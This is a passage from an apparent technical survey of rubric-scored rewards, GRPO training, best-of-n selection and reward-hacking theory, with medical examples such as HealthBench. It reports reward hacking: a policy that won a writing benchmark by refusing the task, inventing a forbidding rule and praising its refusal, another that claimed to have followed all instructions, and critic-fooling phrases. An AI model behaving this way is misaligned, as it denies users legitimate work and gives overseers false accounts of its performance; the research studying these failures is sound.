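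Even a complete rubric and an accurate critic protect the patient only if the weights are right, because enough good features can always outweigh a bad one in a weighted sum. B gains the weight for saying when to seek care and loses the weight for the falsehood, so B would have won if the developer had set the first weight to 5 instead of 3.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the slightly different rule that HealthBench uses. Faults subtract points, only positive weights count toward the denominator, and any negative total becomes zero. Under this rule A scores 7/10 and B scores 6/10. An empty answer scores zero, whereas the first formula gives it 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding the falsehood.

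### One GRPO update

Earlier methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this network and uses the average reward of the group instead. Each output's *advantage* is its distance from that average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

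With only two answers in a group, the advantages would be +1 and −1 however close the scores were, so suppose the policy wrote two more. Answer C names the interaction but is full of jargon and leaves out when to seek care. Answer D is plainly worded but doesn't name the interaction or explain when to seek care. Neither contains a falsehood, so C earns 9 points and D earns 6.

| Answer | Reward, accurate critic | Advantage | Reward, falsehood missed | Advantage |
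|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | +1.07 | 0.79 | +0.34 |
| B (contains the falsehood) | 0.71 | +0.53 | 1.00 | +1.37 |
| C | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.34 |
| D | 0.43 | −1.60 | 0.43 | −1.37 |

In the accurate case the mean is 0.643 and the standard deviation 0.134, so A's advantage is (0.786 − 0.643)/0.134 = 1.07. The update then makes the words of A and B more likely and the words of D less likely. For each word fragment, training tries to increase

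$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta D_{KL}$$

where *ρ* is the fragment's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping limits how far one update can go. If *ε* is 0.2, raising the probability of a fragment in A by more than 20% brings no further gain. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* set its strength *β* to 0.04, while Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out because it didn't improve their policies.

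The update reinforces B even when the critic grades everything correctly. B loses four points for its falsehood but still scores above the group average, which is all GRPO requires. Every fragment in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the false sentence about food as much as the useful list of warning signs. Training on many prompts should partly correct this, because answers like B without the falsehood will score even higher, but the policy has to generate some of those answers first.

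When the critic misses the falsehood, the update reinforces answer B most. A rubric with no item about falsehoods has the same effect. Without that item, the four rewards become 0.7, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Their advantages match the last column of the table because GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes the four points that every answer received for seeming truthful. So critic error and a specification gap can have the same effect on the policy, and a developer could not tell them apart from the update alone.

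For the same reason, the HealthBench rule gives these four answers the same advantages as the first formula. The advantages would differ only if some answer's total fell below zero. HealthBench would then give an answer containing only a falsehood the same score as an empty one, so training would not favor the empty answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so when the outputs are nearly equal in quality, small quirks of the critic can cause as large an update as real differences in quality would. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias for questions that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns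 nothing from that prompt.

This may explain why larger probes produced worse policies in the study by Xie and colleagues, even though they agreed better with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers. The study trained the same policy with probes of three sizes and used GPT-4o to grade the results. The policy scored 0.232 before training, 0.643 after training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, 0.588 with the 4-billion one and 0.506 with the 8-billion one. The larger probes gave more outputs scores near the limit, so GRPO had smaller differences between outputs to learn from. An 8-billion-parameter critic that wrote out its verdicts reached 0.594 and used 25 hours of critic time, compared with 2.3 hours for the smallest probe. Total training time differed much less, at 11.2 hours with the written critic and 8.9 with the probe, because the critic's calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training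 took equally long with both.

### *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested prompt-specific rubrics as GRPO rewards in medicine and science. They collected about 20,000 prompts in each domain from existing datasets, with reference answers written by human experts or stronger models. They then instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini to turn each reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up, and to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Most rubrics were close to the minimum length, with an average of 7.5 criteria.

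One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) over the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 units, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why only a partial correction is safe, and fewer points each for showing the working and using the patient's data. If the reference answer were wrong, the rubric would reward the same mistake.

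The researchers compared two ways of using a rubric. In *explicit aggregation*, the critic answers yes or no for each criterion and a program computes the weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls avoided. In *implicit aggregation*, the critic reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. With 16 outputs per prompt, explicit aggregation takes about 120 verdicts, while implicit aggregation takes 16 ratings.

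They also trained policies on three other rewards: a plain rating from 1 to 10, a rating in which the critic could see the reference answer, and four generic criteria for all prompts, covering correctness, completeness, concision and practical help. The policy in every case was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, and the critic was GPT-4o-mini. They evaluated the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. The 2025 version of the paper gives these scores, in percent:

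| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Plain rating | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating with the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic criteria | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Explicit, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Explicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, o3-mini rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Implicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The best rubric reward beat the plain rating by a relative 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. The 2026 conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* reports gains of up to 31% and 7%.

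The HealthBench gain is large, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rubrics. The critic that gave the plain rating had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, while the rubrics contained facts taken from reference answers. When the critic was given the reference answer, the policy scored 31.6, almost the same as with the best rubric. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the critic information about what a good answer contains, whether as a rubric or a reference answer. A later experiment supports this, since o3-mini's rubrics produced a HealthBench score of 35.9% when it was given the reference answers and 32.4% when it wasn't.

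The best reward in these experiments was also a rating. A critic that read the rubric and gave one overall score did better than a program that added up the critic's verdicts on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues think a critic can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. A critic that gives an overall score may also mark an answer down for a falsehood the rubric doesn't mention, which would partly cover a gap in the specification. But nobody can see which criterion earned the points, and the critic's own biases can affect the score more.

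The wording of some pitfalls may have put explicit aggregation at a disadvantage. The program adds points when an answer meets a pitfall criterion, which assumes the criterion describes avoiding the mistake. The one in the paper's science example does, because it says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. But the pitfall in the acidosis rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", and a critic that takes this literally would give credit for leaving the risks out. It is unclear how many of the roughly 20,000 medical pitfalls have this problem.

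Yang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for research reports. Scoring each criterion separately gave better results than one overall score, by 42.8 to 38.6 after the first pass through the data, and the gap widened to 41.2 to 32.1 after the second. Their critic was a different model, and the outputs were much longer, which may make an overall judgment harder. There doesn't seem to be a general rule yet for which method works better.

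With a weak critic, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the implicit rubric reward led to a HealthBench score of 26.7%, compared with 22.0% for a plain rating. With the 14-billion version, the scores were almost equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%. In another set of runs, the full rubric led to a score of 37.2%. Using only the essential criteria lowered this to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels from the full rubric raised it slightly, to 38.8%.

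### What a rubric-scored benchmark can prove

HealthBench closely resembles the training reward because it also uses a model to grade answers against a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* even used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, for both the rewards and the test. But the test prompts were new, and physicians had written the criteria. A higher score therefore shows that the policy learned something more general than how to satisfy particular rubrics, though it may have learned either to give better medical answers or to write in a style that GPT-4o-mini tends to credit.

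The second possibility is real. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the majority view of their panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4%, respectively. A policy that learns to exploit the wrongly given credit during training would also get inflated scores on a test with the same grader.

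Checking the policy with a different grader removes some of this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with GPT-4o-mini as critic and used HealthBench as an independent check. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept rising. With a stronger critic, the score reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. So a rubric-scored benchmark can expose critic error, and a falling score is good evidence that training has gone wrong.

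A rising score is harder to interpret, because different graders can share a weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a small policy that won about 90% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. The policy won largely by refusing the task, inventing a rule that forbade it and praising its own refusal.

Changing the grader also doesn't fix an omission that the training rubrics and the benchmark share. About 87% of the criteria in the medical training set reward an answer for including something, and only 13% are pitfalls, which describe mistakes to avoid. HealthBench subtracts points only for the faults its physicians thought to list. A policy that learns to mention everything could score well on both while its answers become longer and harder to use.

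GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so a policy can't raise its score by writing answers that a critic overrates. That makes the science result a better kind of evidence, but the gain is small. If the policy trained on the plain rating still scored about 34% in the 2026 version, a 7% relative gain is between two and three percentage points, or about five of the 198 questions. In the 2025 version, the best policy's scores had a standard deviation of four points across four runs. Multiple-choice questions also measure whether the policy knows the science, which is only part of what the rubrics were meant to reward.

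For the rest, someone has to read the answers. Xie and colleagues showed members of their own team 100 pairs of science answers, each with one answer from before training and one from after, without saying which was which. The readers preferred the trained policy's answer in 72 pairs, and GPT-4o, which had graded the policy and supplied the labels for the probe, chose it in 80. These results suggest that training improved the answers overall, but a comparison with the untrained model can't show whether the last few hundred steps helped or did harm.

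## Choosing outputs by a critic's score: theory and generation-time use

A developer can use a critic's score without training the policy. The score can be used to choose among several outputs, or the critic's answers can guide the writing. Selection is also easier to analyse than training, so much of the theory of imperfect scores starts with selection.

### Selecting, steering and revising

In best-of-*n*, the hospital sends each patient the highest-scoring of *n* letters. Nothing carries over to the next patient, so the hospital must generate and grade *n* letters every time. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this method on medical and science questions, using critics that graded against prompt-specific rubrics. A larger model then graded the chosen answers. Compared with a single answer, the best of 4 scored 7.8 points higher on average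 and the best of 40 scored 17.2 points higher. The final grades showed no sign of a decline as *n* grew, but they were also based on rubrics and could miss the same faults the critics missed.

A system can also intervene while the policy is still writing. An early form is CriticControl, the method in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*. It trains a separate network to predict, from the words so far, how likely the finished text is to have an attribute *a*. At each step it adjusts the policy's probability for the next word *x<sub>t</sub>*, given the earlier words *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>:

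$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(a \mid x_{\le t})}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If a half-written sentence has a 40% chance of ending up about space, and adding "orbit" would raise that to 60%, CriticControl multiplies the probability of "orbit" by 1.5. It adjusts only the ten most likely words, so it can't force in a word that makes no sense in context. In a direct comparison, people found its text more on topic than that of an earlier steering method in 53% of cases and less on topic in 32%. Its success rate was 73% on topics that the network had not seen in training and 89% on familiar ones.

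A prompted critic can do something similar with longer pieces of text. In *beam search*, the policy writes several continuations of an unfinished answer, the critic scores each one for how good the finished answer is likely to be, and the system continues from the best. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that this raised a small Qwen model's score on medical questions from 26.4 to as much as 52.3. But it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on science questions at every search budget, from 55.1 with plain generation to between 40.5 and 54.8. One possible reason is that a prompted critic, unlike CriticControl's network, has not been trained to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out.

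The third use is critique and revision, in which the critic comments on a draft and the policy rewrites it. *Constitutional AI* did this to produce training data, but a system can also send the revision straight to the user. In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, one round of feedback improved the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

A critic's results on ranking tests are a poor guide to how well it will do at best-of-*n*, beam search and revision. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested critics on these tasks. Small critics that did about as well as large ones on RewardBench did worse than the large ones on these tasks.

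### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the true quality of the hospital's letters averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the critic's score adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. A typical letter's score is right on average. The highest-scoring of 64 letters, however, is probably both better than most and luckier than most. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for this case. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, and the error averages zero, the expected quality of a letter with score *s* is

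$$\mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

where *μ* is the average quality, *σ<sub>X</sub>* the standard deviation of quality and *σ<sub>Z</sub>* that of the error. With equal spreads, only half of the winner's lead is real. If the letters were more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, only a fifth of it would be.

Suppose instead that the critic scores 95% of letters exactly right, and that the quality of those letters is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other 5% have a true quality of 20, but the critic always gives them full marks because they contain a reassuring phrase. The table gives the average score and quality of the winning letter in both cases.

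| Letters to choose from | Random errors: score | Random errors: true quality | Fooling phrase: score | Fooling phrase: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 68.9 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 97.4 | 52.6 |
| 64 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 99.9 | 22.9 |

When the critic's errors are random, choosing from more letters still improves the winner's quality, although the score overstates that quality by a growing amount. When some letters contain a phrase that fools the critic, the winner's quality peaks with about five letters to choose from and then falls sharply. A letter with the phrase wins whenever there is one, and the chance of having at least one is 19% with 4 letters, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64.

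Random errors also matter more here than in training, where they average out over many updates. Best-of-*n* makes one choice per patient and can't correct it later. Asking the critic several times and averaging the answers would reduce random errors, but not the error caused by the phrase.

### Over-optimisation curves

To compare weak and strong selection, researchers measure how far it moves the policy's outputs from where they started. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average this over the selected outputs. For best-of-*n* the standard formula, with natural logarithms, is

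$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.64 nats for *n* = 4, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 3.17 for *n* = 64, so each of these fourfold increases in *n* adds only a little over one nat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and not always its exact value. In the extreme case of a policy that wrote the same letter every time, selection would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero.

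Gao and colleagues used this measure to plot how true quality rises and falls. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and checked the results with the gold one. Two curves fitted the results:

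$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the original policy, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The subscripts stand for best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. The constants *α* and *β* are fitted to the data. Roughly, *α* measures how fast quality improves at first, and *β* measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 outputs per prompt. The gain would fall back to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million outputs per prompt.

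The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so the same number of nats does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both. A KL penalty of the kind in the GRPO formula did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

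These results are from 2022 and concern reward models trained on comparisons. The same rise and fall has since appeared with rubric rewards, though the constants probably differ.

The amount of training data also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that for a reward learned from *M* comparisons the gain in true quality is at most about

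$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the divergence allowed, *σ* is the standard deviation of true quality, and *p* is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. Once *K* passes log(*pM*), moving the policy further can't raise the limit. More data raises the limit slowly, and squaring the number of comparisons raises it by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

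### Proxies that cannot be hacked

These curves describe how particular proxies fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any proxy could be completely safe. They write *J*<sub>1</sub>(*π*) for the average true reward of a policy *π* and *J*<sub>2</sub>(*π*) for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

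$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy ranks some worse policy above a better one. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It may give two choices the same score when one is better, but it never gives the worse one a higher score.

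The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans it 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and the second scores 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove two general results for environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action.

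- If the set of possible policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of its probabilities, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. (The theorem also allows for a true reward that is constant.)
- If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

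The first result holds because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, since they include slight variations of one another.

The first result is the relevant one for training, because a language model's probabilities can vary continuously. It implies that a rubric is almost certainly hackable if it leaves out anything of value. But a proxy only has to misrank one pair of policies to be hackable, and training may never come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict.

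*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and hacking means ending up with less true reward than that policy earned. In the fooling-phrase example, choosing from 64 letters would count as hacking because quality drops from its starting value of 48.5 to 22.9. Choosing from 16 would not count, even though it gives much lower quality than choosing from 4.

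### Errors among the best outputs

Some errors do far more damage than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that what matters most is whether the proxy can rank the best outputs correctly. Their argument starts from the known solution to training with a KL penalty. The ideal trained policy multiplies the original probability of each output by *e*<sup>*u*/*τ*</sup>, where *u* is the proxy score and *τ* is the strength of the penalty. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *q*(*u*) is the true quality of outputs with score *u*, the trained policy's average quality is

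$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\tau}\, du}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau} - 1)}$$

The exponential gives nearly all the weight to high scores. With *τ* = 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the top tenth of scores. Suppose a critic ranks the worse half of outputs correctly but the better half in reverse order. As training gets stronger, the policy moves towards the output with the highest score, which is only of middling quality, so the policy ends up no better than it started. If the critic reverses the worse half instead, strong training still moves the policy towards the best output.

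The argument assumes that outputs of equal quality always get the same score. A phrase that earns a poor letter full marks breaks this assumption, so ranking good outputs accurately is not enough if bad ones can score as high.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty may give no protection when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The policy can then raise its average score by making a few extremely overrated outputs slightly more likely, which barely increases the KL divergence. A rubric score between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, which is one advantage over a reward model with no upper limit.

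The practical problem is that an ordinary rubric often gives a great answer and an excellent one the same score. *Chasing the Tail* refines the rubric in steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt.
2. The current rubric scores a pool of answers from strong models.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the top two answers and adds or sharpens criteria to tell them apart.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

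In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the refined rubric required a statement that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. The third stage of RubricHub works much like this, but here the researchers tested how much the quality of the compared answers matters. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most varied pool had 16 answers per prompt from several leading models.

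They trained the Qwen3-8B base model with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the critic. The win rates are against Alibaba's finished version of that model, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last column shows how often each rubric picked the better of two strong answers, with ties counted as errors. All figures are percentages.

| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy on strong answers |
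|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | – |
| From the prompt only | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Refined with four great and varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 47.9 |

The improvement is steady and fits the theory. With longer training, the policies trained on the less refined rubrics peaked early and then declined. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and even they ranked fewer than half of the strong pairs correctly.

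GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The researchers did this to rule out differences in preference between the rubric writer and the judge, but it means that some of the gain may be a better fit to GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are more independent because physicians wrote the criteria. Simply training on the Gemini 2.5 Pro answers instead of using rubrics gave a medical win rate of 25.8%, which is higher than the rate for the rubric written from the prompt alone and nearly matches the rate for the one refined with a single great pair.

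### Finding where to stop

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-*n*, true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak can therefore stop there, because no larger *n* will give higher quality.

They also study *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the *n* outputs at random, giving each a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*λs*</sup>, where *s* is its score. With *λ* = 0 all outputs are equally likely, and with a very large *λ* the method is ordinary best-of-*n*. If *λ* = 5 and two letters score 0.9 and 0.7, the first wins about 73% of the time. An output with an undeserved top score therefore no longer wins automatically. A third method, *Best-of-Poisson*, runs best-of-*n* with a randomly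 drawn *n*. It has a single setting to tune and closely approximates the ideal trade-off between score and divergence.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses the setting for any of these methods from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-*n* it looks for the *λ* at which

$$\text{Cov}\left(r_{\text{true}},\, u\right) = 0$$

where *u* is an output's proxy score converted to a rank between 0 and 1, and the covariance is over the outputs that the method selects. At that point, a higher score among the selected outputs no longer goes with higher quality, so favouring high scores more strongly brings no further benefit.

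In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking only among its top-scoring responses. When they reversed the top 5%, soft best-of-*n* with the right *λ* achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once there were about 50 responses to choose from. They then trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to choose among up to 12,600 responses per prompt. Where hacking appeared, tuning *λ* recovered the peak true reward. Some of the reward models' scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those models the best policy was not to select at all.

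*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that earlier analyses of best-of-*n* gave no guarantee about true quality when the reward model is wrong. It proposes a more cautious, "pessimistic" algorithm that uses a different measure of divergence to limit over-optimisation.

HedgeTune needs true scores, which an open-ended attribute lacks. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the reference judge. The hospital might do better to have patients or clinicians grade a few hundred letters across the whole range of scores. It would need to repeat this only if the policy, the critic or the rubric changed.

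### Five rounds of revision

A policy that repeatedly revises text using the critic's comments can also raise the score without improving the text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. A model graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested changes. The same model, with a different prompt, then rewrote the essay. They repeated this five times, with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4. Three human annotators with humanities backgrounds graded every version using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

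With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and stayed high, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays were improving.

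When Pan and colleagues had the same model grade each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the model's scores and the human ones was statistically significant only when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and judge based on the same model share the same blind spots. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge that didn't see the earlier rounds was the same model too. The shared history seems to matter more, and a developer can easily remove it by grading each draft in a new conversation. The study is small and its models are old, so it is better evidence that such a gap can occur than of how often it occurs now.

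### Where prompted critics depart from the theory

Khalaf and colleagues assume that every output gets its own score, but prompted critics often produce ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different numbers, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Choosing by its scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

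A common check, the correlation between the critic's scores and the reference scores across all answers, would have missed this problem. For GPT-5 that correlation was 0.47, but much of it came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Best-of-*n* only compares answers to the same prompt, and within a single prompt the correlation was 0.27. The improvement also depended heavily on the critic. On a smaller set of prompts, selecting with the newer GPT-5.2 gained 69% of the possible improvement, while selecting with Llama 3.3 70B gained 19%.

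Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also finds that critics of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound attempt out of a group than at telling it from a single flawed one.

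Ties also limit how strongly a system can optimise. With equal weights, the hospital's three yes/no questions allow only four different scores. Once several letters get three yeses, the system chooses among them at random, so writing more letters uses more compute without making the selection much stricter. The divergence is then smaller than log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so a short checklist may limit both the gain and the harm.

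The fitted curves are also harder to apply to a prompted critic. The constants found by Gao and colleagues vary with the reward model's size and the number of comparisons in its training data, and the limit derived by Aouad and colleagues depends directly on the number of comparisons. A prompted critic has no comparable number for "plain" or "funny". Its errors depend on the wording of the questions, so a developer who rewrites one criterion may move the peak without knowing in which direction.

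A prompted critic also processes the output as language, so claims in the output can affect its score. The *AdvancedIF* policy, for example, earned credit by stating that it had followed all instructions. Gao and colleagues did not analyze deliberate manipulation of the proxy because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

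Finally, in most of these experiments the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so more data or a larger model brings its scores closer to the gold model's. Neither fixes a specification gap in a rubric, and a larger *n* makes it more likely that one of the policy's outputs exploits the gap, as the six-page letter does.

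## Tests of critics and rubrics without any training

Before the hospital uses a critic to train or select anything, it can test the critic on existing letters. Clinicians and the critic grade the same letters, and the hospital counts how often the critic agrees with the clinicians. It can also keep the critic and change the rubric to find out whether its questions lead to the right verdicts. Because the letters stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the critic or the rubric.

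### Agreement with physicians

HealthBench comes with a large test of this kind, in which physicians judged whether a given answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. This is more disagreement than it sounds, because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on only about 35% of cases.

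The same imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure of a critic, since a critic that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses *macro F1*. For each of the two verdicts, F1 combines precision (how often the critic is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (the share of cases deserving that verdict that it identifies). Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always answers "met" scores about 0.44.

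GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, scored 0.709. Physicians graded against each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, ran the same test with Google's much smaller Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians overall. Human agreement was similar in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and found that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts.

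So a good critic matches a physician about as often as another physician does. Scores on this measure can't rise much further, because when two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them. The score also depends heavily on which expert judgment the critic is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes a critic that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

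A critic that reaches this ceiling may still be a worse source of reward than a physician. Physicians' disagreements don't seem to lean consistently in one direction. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being more lenient than others and 15.8% to the criterion. The other 81.8% depends on the individual case. Some of it may be inconsistency, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the amount is unknown. Averaging several physicians' verdicts would remove much of that kind of error, but a critic that errs just as often may always err in the same direction.

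Better-written cases would reduce disagreement among physicians a little. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty, and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

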